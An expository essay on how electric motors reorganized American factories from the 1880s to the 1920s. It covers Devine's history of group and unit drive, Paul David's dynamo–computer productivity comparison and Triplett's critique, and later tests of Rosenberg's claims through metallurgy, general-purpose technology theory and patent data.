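# Nathan Rosenberg on electricity and the reorganization of industry, and its use as a precedent for AI

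## How electric motors changed the factory, 1880s to 1920s

Between about 1880 and 1930, American manufacturers replaced steam engines and water wheels with electric motors as the direct source of power for most of their machines. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1998), in *The Role of Electricity in Industrial Development*, described how electric power let manufacturers redesign factories, start new industries and produce more flexibly. This history is used as a precedent for artificial intelligence (AI) because the large gains came decades after the first motors, once firms had rebuilt their plants around them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, apply it to software that carries out long tasks on a user's behalf, and suggest that the early effects of such tools may understate their eventual effect on productivity.

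The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines labor productivity as real output per hour worked, so it can rise simply because each worker has more machinery. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital combined, so its growth is the part of output growth that added labor and capital do not explain. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to make further inventions. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its users over time.

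Later writers rely on the work of Warren Devine, an energy analyst at Oak Ridge Associated Universities in Tennessee, for how the factory floor changed. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reconstructs the change from engineering journals and the debates of technical societies, and compares it with national figures on horsepower and productivity.

### Line-shaft drive, with steam and then with a motor

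In a typical steam-powered factory of the 1880s, one engine ran all the machines. It turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor. Belts connected the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts connected the countershafts to the machines. Under this arrangement, called line-shaft drive, the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Belts running through holes in the ceiling carried power to the upper floors. Fire could spread through these holes, so owners often enclosed the belts in expensive "belt towers".

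The shafts turned from the morning start to the evening shutdown, even if only a few machines were in use. When a line shaft broke, a whole room stopped, and when the engine broke, the factory might stop. A large plant could have thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of drip oilers, and the machine operators spent part of their day filling the oilers and tightening stretched belts. Estimates from the time put the power lost in turning the shafting at between a third and three-quarters of the engine's output. As Devine explains in a longer 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, the range is so wide partly because friction hardly changed with the load, so the shafts took most of the power when few machines were running.

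Manufacturers probably first used motors to drive machinery in 1883. Two years later Frank Sprague, who had worked for Thomas Edison, brought out the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower. Most buyers put the motor where the engine had been and kept the same layout and belts, so their factories were as exposed to breakdowns as before. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which drew its electricity from a dam upriver, the motors stood in the basement next to the engines they had replaced. One of them drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys and shafts.

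Such a firm gained cheaper or more convenient power, but only in certain places. A small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, against as little as 1.5 pounds for a large one, so a small shop could often save money by buying current from a central station. A big mill was usually better off keeping its steam engine, unless it could bring in cheap hydroelectric power from a distance. The historian Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, likewise argues that electricity could hardly compete on energy cost where steam was already established, and had to do something that steam could not easily do. Early on, people thought its advantage would be social, because small motors would help craft workshops survive competition from big factories.

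Devine sees practical reasons for bolting motors to old line shafts, though the practice can look like a failure of imagination in hindsight. The shafts were already in place, manufacturers knew their faults, and a motor improved the system while changing only its front end. One Maine shoe factory was still working this way in 1962.

### Group drive

In 1891 the mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding argued that electricity should distribute power within the factory as well as bring it there. He proposed dividing the machines into groups, each with a short line shaft driven by its own motor, an arrangement known as group drive. The General Electric plant at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to try it on a large scale. Its 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, a little over 120 feet per motor, across perhaps 40 shops.

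Because the short shafts could point in any direction, the shape of factory buildings began to change. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building. Driving the machines in those wings with belts from a central shaft would have been very difficult. Firms could also bring related operations together in one department. They could move the steam plant, which now ran a generator, into the basement or a separate building and use the space for production. Walls and floors no longer needed holes for shafts and belts, so firms could confine a fire to one room, and many then paid lower insurance premiums.

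A broken shaft now stopped only one department, and a firm could run a single department at night without turning every shaft in the building. The fuel savings were modest. Devine calls a 20 to 25% cut in coal use typical, a figure that seems to come from one firm, the Morris Safe Company of Massachusetts, which compared its new 1895 plant with an older shop doing the same kind of work. Even short shafts wasted a lot of power. In one 1895 test, a 3-horsepower motor drove seven lathes and a grindstone, and the shafting took 56 to 88% of the power, depending on how many of the tools were running.

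Some buyers were already paying for advantages other than fuel savings. In 1893, a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted General Electric's bid although it was the most expensive. General Electric offered seventeen ceiling-mounted alternating-current motors, which took up no floor space, spread less dirt than long shafts did, and gave off no sparks in the lint-filled air.

### Unit drive

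The last step was to take out the shafts and give each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Engineers in the 1890s mostly advised against it except for the largest machines, but by 1904 most observers expected it to become standard for nearly all large tools.

It used less energy again. At the US Government Printing Office, thirteen presses on a shared drive took 0.553 watt-hours per impression, against 0.485 with separate motors. With only five of the thirteen running, the shared drive needed more than 0.83 watt-hours per impression, while the separate motors still needed 0.485. But the larger changes were on the floor:

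- **Layout.** Machines could stand in the order of the work, so that material traveled less. All the floor space became equally useful, and the Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging the building.
- **Cranes and tools.** Overhead shafting had kept traveling cranes out of most of the factory. With the headroom clear, a crane could lift heavy work in and out of machines anywhere in the plant, a job that often took longer than the cutting itself. Workers could also carry portable power tools to a large workpiece.
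- **Buildings.** Roofs no longer had to hold up tons of shafts and pulleys, so they could be lighter and cheaper. Some new buildings had skylights. The belts had blocked the light and the oiled shafts had kept greasy dust in the air, and both were gone.
- **Breakdowns.** A failed motor stopped one machine.
- **Expansion.** A firm with line shafts had to plan for growth from the start or replace the system later, since additions made the machines run unevenly. With unit drive it could add a department and keep working while the builders were there. In a case study of the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Waterbury, Connecticut, the historian Ethan Kapstein gives this as the main reason for the firm's switch.

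The speed of belt-driven machines was hard to control because belts slipped under load and the two or three pulleys on a typical shaft gave only a few speeds. As a result, work often went more slowly than it could have. Direct-current motors solved this problem by letting the operator vary the speed over a range of three or four to one with a rheostat. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler, but nobody could yet vary their speed without hurting their performance. This limitation mattered less as manufacturers bought more special-purpose machines, which needed only a narrow range of speeds. Devine leaves open whether the cheaper motors caused this specialization or resulted from it.

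Not all firms went through these stages in order. Some probably went straight from steam to unit drive, and for most of the period all the arrangements were in use somewhere.

### What the change was worth

Devine's horsepower figures show how fast motors spread. The productivity indexes beside them come from the economist John Kendrick and take 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric motors (thousand hp) | All machine drive (thousand hp) | Electric share | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
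|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 475 | 9,853 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 18,563 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 29,394 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 43,158 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour in manufacturing rose 12% in the ten years before 1919 and 72% in the ten years after. Output per unit of capital had fallen for four decades, then rose by half between 1919 and 1929. Manufacturers produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with about 5% fewer hours of labor and 8% more capital. Labor and capital together grew too little to explain this increase, so nearly all of it counts as growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

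Motors already supplied more than half of drive capacity in 1919, yet output per unit of capital was then at its lowest. Devine argues that the kind of drive mattered more than the number of motors, and that unit drive became the usual kind only after the First World War. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which plants used which system, so Devine infers this from several signs. A General Electric engineer was still defending group drive for many uses in 1926, and the average motor running on purchased power shrank from 9.3 horsepower in 1919 to 7.1 in 1939, as one would expect if more motors drove single machines. The productivity figures cover all of manufacturing and reflect other changes besides electrification. Devine's 1982 report also discusses the rise of large firms run by salaried managers, which matured in the same years and could have raised output per worker too.

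Driving the machines was a small part of a product's cost, so a change of drive could save a firm far more by raising output than by cutting the fuel bill. Fuel or purchased current usually made up between 0.5 and 3% of the cost of a product, and the whole cost of mechanical drive was probably closer to 5% than 10%. Take a product that costs 100 to make: 50 for materials, 3 for fuel, and 47 for everything else, chiefly wages, buildings and machines. If group drive cuts the fuel bill by 25%, the firm saves 0.75. If a better layout lets the same workers and machines produce 20% more, the firm spreads the 47 over 1.2 times as many units. That brings it down to about 39 per unit, a saving of nearly 8, or about ten times the fuel saving. The 3%, 25% and 20% come from Devine's sources, and the rest of the split is illustrative. Even if output rose by only 10%, the saving would be more than five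 times that on fuel, provided that the firm could sell the extra goods.

Managers of the time reasoned in much the same way. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, would have put in electric motors even if the motors had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

The evidence for the output gains is weak. The most often repeated figure, a gain of 20 to 30% or more from the same floor space, machinery and workforce, comes from F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, who in 1901 summarized what manufacturers had told technical meetings. A Rhode Island cotton firm reported more than 25%. The chief electrician of the Printing Office reported 15%, worth $45,000. Other testimony came from sales engineers at firms that made electrical equipment. These people knew their shops, but many of them had chosen or sold the motors, and plants that gained nothing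 had little reason to present a paper about it. The closest to a test came from a shop that ran similar machines side by side, one on a belt and one on a motor, and judged that metal could be removed at least twice as fast as had originally been possible. That is the speed of one operation, and a factory's output depends on much else. None of these reports is a controlled comparison of plants that electrified with similar plants that did not.

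### Why it took forty years

Devine's account describes four practical obstacles to unit drive. The first was that few manufacturers would write off engines and shafting with years of service left in them, so unit drive spread mostly through new buildings.

Machine tools were a second problem. Makers had always built them with pulleys for a belt, and in 1901 most tools were still not designed to connect directly to a motor. Some machines ran only marginally better with their own motor than on a shaft. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their product line to motors. That year one engineer called for a complete redesign of machine tools around the motor, but a 1928 textbook still described only a "trend" toward building the motor into the machine.

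Then there was the price of the motors. Unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive for the same machines. Suppose that twelve machines each need up to 5 horsepower, but seldom work hard at the same moment. A single 10-horsepower motor might carry the group, because it has to meet only the average load plus a margin. With unit drive each machine must have its own 5 horsepower in reserve, which makes 60 in all. Savings on shafting and roofs sometimes covered the extra cost, but equipping a plant with unit drive usually came out somewhat dearer. (The same arithmetic means that the motors' share of horsepower in the table somewhat overstates their share of the work done.)

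Finally, a factory needed a supply of electricity. Until about 1914 the electric utilities had less generating capacity than factories, railroads, mines and other industrial users combined. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but small firms could seldom afford to do this. By 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of manufacturers' motor capacity. Steam turbines and alternating current had made large central stations cheap to run, and the utilities wanted more customers to use their capacity. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and provided engineering and installation for free. The engineering help was useful because buying motors did not by itself make a plant more productive, and someone had to work out where the machines should go.

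Ausubel and Marchetti (1997), in *Elektron*, attribute the delay to resistance that was "more mental than economic or technical". They have a point about the 1880s, when most manufacturers saw electricity only as a way of bringing power to the building, and Devine also thinks that a change of outlook had to come first. But their evidence is a curve drawn from Devine's horsepower table, which shows that the replacement took about fifty years but not why. A manufacturer in 1905 who was fully convinced of unit drive would still have had a sound old plant, lathes built for belts, higher motor costs and, in many towns, no utility able to supply the current. The old plant that was still worth running became central to Paul David's explanation of the delay.

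## Paul David's comparison of the dynamo and the computer, 1989 to 1999

In the 1980s American companies bought more computers every year, yet productivity grew more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the official figures of the time, given in Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998), labor productivity grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1% a year afterwards, while growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this combination of fast technical progress and slow measured productivity growth the productivity paradox.

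In 1989 Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, proposed that much the same thing had happened before. He wrote in *Computer and Dynamo* that in 1900 people could have found electric dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". A dynamo is an electric generator, but David uses the word for electric power technology as a whole.

### The argument of 1989 and 1990

David gave a short version of his argument to the American Economic Association in 1990. According to History News Network's summary, light bulbs existed by 1879 and London and New York had power stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have seen little gain in business efficiency. The first power stations were then 19 years old, the same age as the first microprocessors in 1990. Electrification did not raise productivity growth in manufacturing until the early 1920s, when slightly more than half of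 factory drive was electric, so it was too early in 1990 to conclude that computers would not raise productivity.

The comparison depends heavily on when the computer age began. If it began in the early 1950s, when firms could first buy commercial computers, economists in 1990 were nearly forty years into it, about as far as manufacturers were into the electrical age in 1920.

David also compared how far each technology had spread. A later restatement, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000), uses estimates that computers did 0.56% of the work done by all business equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. Electric motors had supplied about 5% of factory horsepower in 1899 and 11% in 1904. By this measure, too, the economy of the late 1980s looked like the factories of about 1900, although a share of the work done by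 business equipment is rather different from a share of horsepower.

The gains from a cost-saving technology tend to come late for an arithmetical reason: it adds most to TFP growth only after the halfway mark of its diffusion. Suppose that a new method needs a fraction *d* less labor and capital per unit of output than the old one, and that a share *s* of output already comes from it. Average input per unit is then 1 − *ds*. If diffusion follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, *s* rises by *ks*(1 − *s*) a year, where *k* sets the pace, and the new method adds

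*kds*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ds*)

to annual TFP growth. With *d* at 25%, this is highest when *s* is about 54%. When *s* is 5%, it is only about a sixth as large. The algebra takes the saving *d* as given, though, and whether computers saved much was exactly what people doubted.

Why did diffusion take so long? David's main answer is the first of Devine's obstacles, old plants that were still worth running. A firm that already owns a plant compares the running cost of the old one with the full cost of a new one, because it has already spent the money on the old one. Say that the old plant costs 100 a year to run, and an electric one would cost 80 to run plus 30 a year to pay for its construction. The firm keeps the old plant, even though anybody building from scratch would choose the electric one. (The numbers are illustrative.)

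The advantages of unit drive were clear in principle by 1904, but factory architects and engineers still had to learn how to apply it in detail to many kinds of plant. David thinks that computers required at least as much learning, and that the personal computer made that learning harder. During the 1980s it displaced single-purpose machines such as dedicated word processors. Documents looked better, but the organization of office work changed little. Many firms used personal computers as terminals for their mainframes and so paid for both systems, much as earlier firms had when they added motors to their shafting.

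David's remaining point concerns measurement. Firms often use a new technology first to make new or better products, and the statistics record these badly. Statisticians usually wait to add a product to a price index until it has won a good share of its market, by which time its steepest price cuts are over. They therefore record too much inflation and too little growth in output. The problem may have been getting worse: on one rough calculation, new products rose from 9% to 46% of the goods in an average American supermarket between 1975 and 1992. The national accounts also left out most complementary investment, meaning the spending on redesign, training and new methods that a technology needs before it pays off fully. (The later idea of a productivity J-curve develops this point.)

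David did not claim that measurement problems alone explained the productivity slowdown. He and Moses Abramovitz, another Stanford economist, calculated how much of the slowdown came from the growth of services and other activities whose output is hard to measure. Even under extreme assumptions, this shift could explain only 12% of the fall in labor productivity growth.

### Electrification and the labor market of the 1920s

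David and Wright (1999) examined the electrical half of the comparison more closely in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. TFP in US manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, and the exception, transportation equipment, had already done unusually well in the decade before.

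The economist Arnold Harberger had distinguished growth like yeast, which makes everything rise together, from growth like mushrooms, which appear in scattered places for unrelated reasons. He found that American growth in the 1970s and 1980s was the mushroom type. David and Wright found yeast-like growth in the 1920s and concluded that something had affected nearly all of manufacturing at once.

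They name two causes, which arose mostly independently but coincided in the same decade. The first is electrification. Cheap power from regional utilities and good conditions for investment let firms build new plants around unit drive. Output per unit of capital had fallen in all seventeen industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but it rose in fifteen of them during the 1920s. It tended to rise more in the industries that electrified more.

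The other cause was the labor market. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants had arrived each year. The war stopped most of this immigration, and legislation in the early 1920s kept the numbers down. After 1920, industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Electrified plants gave employers another reason to want steady workers, because a mistake at one point could hold up everything after it. Employers looked for people who could read, calculate and learn a series of routines, and the growing American high schools supplied them.

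Expensive labor by itself would normally lead firms to use more machinery per worker, which would raise output per hour and tend to lower output per unit of capital. In the 1920s, however, industries where output per hour grew faster also tended to have faster growth in output per unit of capital. This fits David and Wright's view that better plants and better use of labor reinforced each other. We can't tell from this pattern how much each contributed, because both changes reached nearly every industry in the same decade. Ford's assembly methods and new equipment for moving materials also spread during those years. David and Wright treat these as feeding into electrification, although they concede that moving materials by machine did not strictly need electricity.

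### The British comparison

The surge is stronger evidence about general-purpose technologies if it also happened outside the United States. Britain is a useful check because its economy did badly in the 1920s, with lost export markets and an overvalued pound. David and Wright take the British figures from the economic historians Matthews, Feinstein and Odling-Smee. TFP in British manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year between 1873 and 1913 and by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. The capital needed per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group, and the three historians listed electrification first among the reasons.

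Britain started later. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and the board built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. Yet by the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright infer that a follower country can adopt a mature technology quickly because it doesn't have to repeat the pioneer's mistakes.

Quick adoption brought Britain a far smaller acceleration than America's, even though real wages jumped in both countries between 1913 and 1924. This weakens the labor-market explanation if it rests on wages alone. David and Wright answer that American firms were long used to expensive labor and could hire high school graduates, while in Britain apprenticeship was declining and nothing comparable had replaced it. That is plausible but hard to test, because the two countries differed in so many other ways.

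### What the comparison could predict

David and Wright are more cautious than many people who cite them. They think the history of electrification gave good grounds for saying, around 1990, that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but they deny that it showed that a productivity surge had to come or when it would. The path of a new technology depends on what firms and governments expect and decide, and in 1999 most of those decisions still lay ahead. They also warn that a close match between two sets of figures is more likely to be a coincidence than a sign of the same causes.

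They named some changes that might bring a broad surge in productivity: handheld devices for particular jobs, office networks, computerized ordering and invoicing between firms, and work from home, which would save office space. All of these would require firms to change how they organized work.

### Triplett's objection

Jack Triplett, a former chief economist of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, doubted that electricity was an instructive analogy for the computer, mainly because their prices had behaved so differently. The price of computing power had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000 in about 45 years, or about 16% a year, whereas electricity, by David's own account, began to get cheaper only in its fourth decade.

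Because of this, Triplett argues, the two technologies spread in opposite order. A mill beside a stream had no reason to turn its cheap water power into electricity and back again, so electricity went first to new sites and new uses, and replaced the old sources of power only much later. Computers first replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters, and found new uses afterwards. Firms computerize the most valuable tasks first, so Triplett expected later uses to be worth less and less. As a graduate student he had waited to use the computer, but now the one on his desk sat idle until he needed it. Old machines did not delay adoption, since firms discarded them long before they wore out.

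David replied with different price figures. By one estimate, the price of computer services, covering both hardware and software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, close to the 7.0% a year for electric power from 1899 to 1948. David found it odd to compare six years with forty-nine, so he looked for a period when electricity was about as old as the microprocessor was in 1987 to 1993. From 1892 to 1902, the price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year, about a sixth as fast as that of computer services, which seems to support Triplett. The rate of decline then rose to 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

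David's stronger reply is that the price of a machine is only one influence on the pace of change, since firms also have to adapt the methods and routines around it. A firm can scrap a computer after three years and keep the same job descriptions, approval procedures and twenty-year-old programs. Triplett's objection therefore rules out the old-plant explanation for hardware, but it doesn't remove the need to reorganize. Triplett gives evidence of how hard reorganizing was, including a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects before completion. He offers it in support of another possibility, that computers were less productive than people thought, and in 1998 the figures were consistent with either view.

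### How much of the growth came from electricity?

The American productivity figures behind the comparison have also changed. David and Wright relied on John Kendrick's 1961 estimates. In *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) replaced these with new estimates for 38 industries between 1899 and 1941, which include hard-to-measure services and account better for the quality of labor. They found that TFP grew more slowly than Kendrick had estimated, that its growth varied widely between periods, and that the growth was spread broadly across industries.

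The broad spread of growth across industries fits David and Wright's comparison to yeast. But Bakker and colleagues reject the claim that four "great inventions", electricity among them, were the main cause of the growth. An earlier version of their paper, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2015), called the pattern consistent with "many diverse sources of innovation". Growth in many industries can come from one technology they all use or from many separate improvements, and we cannot tell which from the spread alone.

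The timing gives some support to David and Wright, since separate improvements would be unlikely to speed up in 13 of 14 industry groups in the same decade. The link between electrification and output per unit of capital is further evidence. But the wage rise and the investment boom were also common to all these industries and could also explain the timing. Electrification may still have been an important cause of the 1920s surge, but the new estimates make it harder to credit electricity with most of the period's growth.

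### What happened after 1995

US productivity growth did pick up. In the revised official figures, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% a year over the next ten years. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, a consensus emerged that information technology was the foundation of the revival. Not everyone expected the revival to last. Gordon (2000) doubted how much the Internet would add, partly because people were using it at work for personal purposes such as trading shares.

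David had called himself a cautious optimist and thought the slow growth was unlikely to persist. He was right, but the revival in growth is weaker evidence for his explanation of the delay. Part of the revival came from the computer industry itself, which was making far better machines for the same money. This would have raised measured productivity even if no customer had reorganized anything. The timing doesn't closely fit his explanation either. By his own projection, computers provided a little under 38% of equipment services in 1997, so growth picked up well before they reached 50%. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared computing with steam and electricity and found that computing's contribution to growth was already relatively large before 1995, which would mean there was less of a delay to explain.

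The revival was also short. From about 2005 until 2019, output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year, roughly the same rate as before the computer boom. TFP growth in US manufacturing also slowed after the electrical surge, from 5.3% a year in the 1920s to about 2% between 1929 and 1937, but that was still nearly three times the 0.7% a year between 1889 and 1909.

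## Rosenberg's 1998 essay and later tests of its claims

Rosenberg's essay appeared in *The Energy Journal* a year before David and Wright's paper. It is more about what the gains from electricity were than about David's question of why they came so late. Its four main sections cover the second industrial revolution, the features of electrification, industrial power, and metallurgy. Rosenberg made three claims about electricity: it let manufacturers redesign their factories, it made new industries possible, and it made production more flexible.

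The wave of new technology that followed the age of steam and cotton is often called the second industrial revolution. According to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, many scholars before the Second World War thought it rested on electricity, the internal-combustion engine, and new materials that cheap electricity made possible, such as aluminum and alloy steel. In this account, electricity both powered machines and made new materials possible. The history of unit drive is evidence mainly about the first use.

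### Why the form of energy matters

Rosenberg and the energy economist Sam Schurr both held that the form of energy matters as well as the quantity. Schurr started from a puzzle in the American figures, which Toman and Jemelkova summarize in *Energy and Economic Development* (2002). Between the end of the First World War and 1973, energy prices were flat or falling and productivity rose strongly. Firms used less energy per unit of output, even though one would expect them to have replaced labor with machines and used more.

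Energy use per unit of output fell partly because the economy had moved toward goods and services that need less energy, and because equipment wasted less fuel. Schurr thought the rest came from a change in the kind of energy. Liquid fuels and especially electricity let firms adopt new processes, equipment and locations, which raised the output of their labor and capital. Firms used more energy relative to labor and capital, but output grew faster than energy use. For example, if a firm uses 30% more energy per worker and each worker produces 60% more, energy per unit of output falls by about 19%.

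The National Academies' *Examples of Electrification and Productivity Gains* gives two physical reasons why electricity is useful. It is a highly ordered form of energy, so equipment can convert it efficiently for many purposes. It also arrives at standard frequencies and voltages and leaves no waste at the point of use, so manufacturers can design equipment without adapting it to each site. Users can apply heat exactly where a job needs it and control the temperature closely.

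In practice, much of flexible production comes from this control. A laser can cut saw-blade blanks to a customer's specifications, with shorter delivery times than conventional stamping. Cutting titanium aircraft parts with lasers took 60 to 65% less labor than with band saws, although the laser system cost $96,000 and the saw $2,000.

The economist Dale Jorgenson tested Schurr's idea using data on 35 sectors of the American economy from 1958 to 1979. He called technical progress "electricity-using" if it raised electricity's share in the value of production. In his model, cheaper electricity speeds up productivity growth in sectors with this kind of progress. Toman and Jemelkova report that progress was electricity-using in 23 sectors, including 15 of the 21 in manufacturing. But by the same test, progress favored other forms of energy in 28 sectors. These results support a link between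 energy and productivity but don't show that electricity was special. The data also start about thirty years after the main period of factory redesign.

Most works that cite Rosenberg's essay follow this line of research. They examine whether electricity use and economic growth are related, for instance in Africa or the Gulf states, and few are about how factories are organized.

### Aluminum and electric steel

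Iron makers heat ore with carbon, which takes the oxygen out of it. Aluminum holds its oxygen much more tightly, so this method is impractical for aluminum. Smelters instead dissolve alumina, an oxide refined from bauxite ore, in a bath of molten cryolite at about 950°C and pass a strong direct current through it. At the negative electrode, aluminum ions gain electrons and become liquid metal, which collects at the bottom. The oxygen moves to the positive electrode, which is made of carbon, and combines with it:

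2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

Aluminum smelters can hardly replace electricity with other inputs, because the current itself separates the metal from the oxygen. In *Electricity demand in primary aluminum smelting*, Mork (1979) used data from American and Norwegian plants and a Japanese average to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.1. This means that if electricity becomes 10% more expensive relative to the other inputs, smelters' use of electricity relative to those inputs falls by only about 1%.

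In steelmaking, electricity competes with an older method. A conventional mill heats iron ore with coke and limestone in a blast furnace, then blows oxygen through the molten iron to make steel. It can add only a limited amount of scrap, because burning fuel doesn't produce intense enough heat to melt scrap economically. In an electric arc furnace, a current jumps through the air between electrodes and the metal, and this arc is hot enough to melt a load entirely of scrap. Operators control the steel's composition mainly by choosing the scrap.

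The National Academies' comparison of typical costs, in 1982 dollars per ton of molten steel, shows where the savings came from:

| Cost | Blast furnace and oxygen furnace | Electric furnace with scrap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 92.40 | 117.25 |
| Energy | 63.80 | 21.00 |
| Interest on capital | 33.00 | 12.25 |
| Labor | 8.80 | 7.00 |
| Maintenance and overhead | 22.00 | 17.50 |
| Total | 220.00 | 175.00 |

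Electric steelmaking used scrap, which cost more than ore, but its other costs were all lower. It took about a third as much energy as the blast-furnace route, even counting the fuel burned at the power station, largely because scrap is already metal. The average electric mill could produce under 0.5 million tons a year, compared with over 3 million for a blast-furnace mill, so steelmakers could build small mills near their customers. These mills could make small batches to order on short schedules, which is also evidence for the claim about flexibility.

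Neither gain came from replacing steam engines. A steam turbine may generate the electricity, but the smelter uses the current to remove oxygen from alumina and the furnace uses it to melt scrap, neither of which a steam engine's mechanical power could do. Devine's horsepower figures therefore leave these uses out, as does any comparison between computers and electricity that relies on the share of machines with motors.

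Electrochemistry and electrometallurgy also developed on their own timetables. Ayres, Ayres and Pokrovsky (2004), in *On the Efficiency of US Electricity Usage since 1900*, report that chemicals made by electrolysis rose from 3% of American chemical output by value in 1899 to 15% by 1920, before the productivity surge of the 1920s, mainly because power had become cheap. Electric steel took far longer to reach the mass market. Electric furnaces made mostly alloy and stainless steel until about 1960, and ordinary carbon steel became their main product only after 1970.

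Some of the new industries did not last in their first form. In 1892 T. L. Willson brought out an electric-furnace process for making calcium carbide, which gives off acetylene gas when it meets water. By 1899 Germany alone had 8,000 acetylene plants, supplying a million gas jets. Electric light and a better gas mantle soon took most of the city lighting market from acetylene, which became a welding fuel and a raw material for chemicals. Over the century, motors used far more American electricity than any other application, so metallurgy adds to the case for electricity's importance, but the factory motor remains central to it.

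### Why inventors may wait for each other

Rosenberg cites a theory that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg published in 1995 as *General purpose technologies: "Engines of growth"?* They argued that a general-purpose technology and the inventions of its users raise each other's value. A better motor makes it more worthwhile to redesign a lathe around it, and more lathes built for motors make it more worthwhile to improve the motor. In symbols, let *z* be the quality of the general-purpose technology, *T* the level of the user's own technology and *V*(*z*, *T*) the user's return. The assumption is that

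∂²*V* / ∂*z*∂*T* > 0

so each further step in *T* is worth more when *z* is higher.

Suppose that a motor maker can develop a better motor for 10, and a lathe builder can redesign its lathes for 10. If both go ahead they share gains of 30 equally, so each is 5 better off. If only one does, the gains are just 4, each firm gets 2, and the one that invested loses 8. Each firm should therefore invest if it expects the other to invest, and hold back otherwise. The two can remain stuck even though both would profit from moving together. (The figures are illustrative.)

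Even if each firm trusts the other, there may be too little invention. If the motor costs 18 to develop, the two projects together cost 28 and still bring in 30, but the motor maker's share is only 15, so it won't develop the motor. Two firms could solve this with a contract. A contract is much harder to arrange with hundreds of users, because everyone who buys motors enlarges the market for better ones, and other users benefit without paying.

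This would be a reason for delay even if nobody owned an old plant. It fits the fact that machine-tool makers were still building for belts in 1901, and Detroit Edison's free engineering help looks like one way to solve the problem. It also implies that the early version of a technology may be a poor guide to its eventual value. Rosenberg and David Mowery similarly wrote in a separate chapter, *Twentieth-Century Technological Change* (2000), that scientific and technological advances needed a lot of refinement before they had their economic effect.

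The theory predicts many inventions by users. Economists disagree about whether it also predicts a slowdown followed by a surge in national productivity. Elhanan Helpman, who developed models of the theory with Trajtenberg, expected both. Richard Lipsey and his co-authors argued that a slowdown need not occur, and that growth at any time depends on several general-purpose technologies at different stages.

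### Patents as evidence of further invention

Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, tested whether electricity had prompted inventions in many fields. They studied patents held by publicly traded American companies in the 1920s and used later citations to judge how widely other inventors had drawn on them. They rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

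The usual citation measure of a patent's generality is 1 − Σ*s*ⱼ², where *s*ⱼ is the share of later citations to the patent that come from technical field *j*. A patent scores 0 if all of these citations come from one field, and 0.8 if they come equally from five fields.

The result is relevant to the claim about new industries, and more directly to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory. It has little relevance to factory redesign, because engineers who rearranged machines in the order of the work seldom had anything to patent. Citations are also an uncertain measure of influence over such a long period. Petralia (2017) points out in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* that the method depends on citations capturing the knowledge in a patent and on citing habits staying stable enough over the decades. Someone designing a machine tool in 1980 would have had little reason to cite a 1925 motor patent,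 even if the tool depended heavily on motors.

Petralia used patents from the period itself instead. Electrical and electronic inventions grew from about 1% of American patents in 1850 to almost 10% in 1930. Petralia (2020), in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, sets out three measures, one for each part of the usual definition:

- the growth rate of patenting, for how much room a technology has to improve;
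- the spread of its vocabulary through the text of all other patents, for its range of uses;
- how often inventors claim it together with other technologies in the same patent, for its connection with other inventions.

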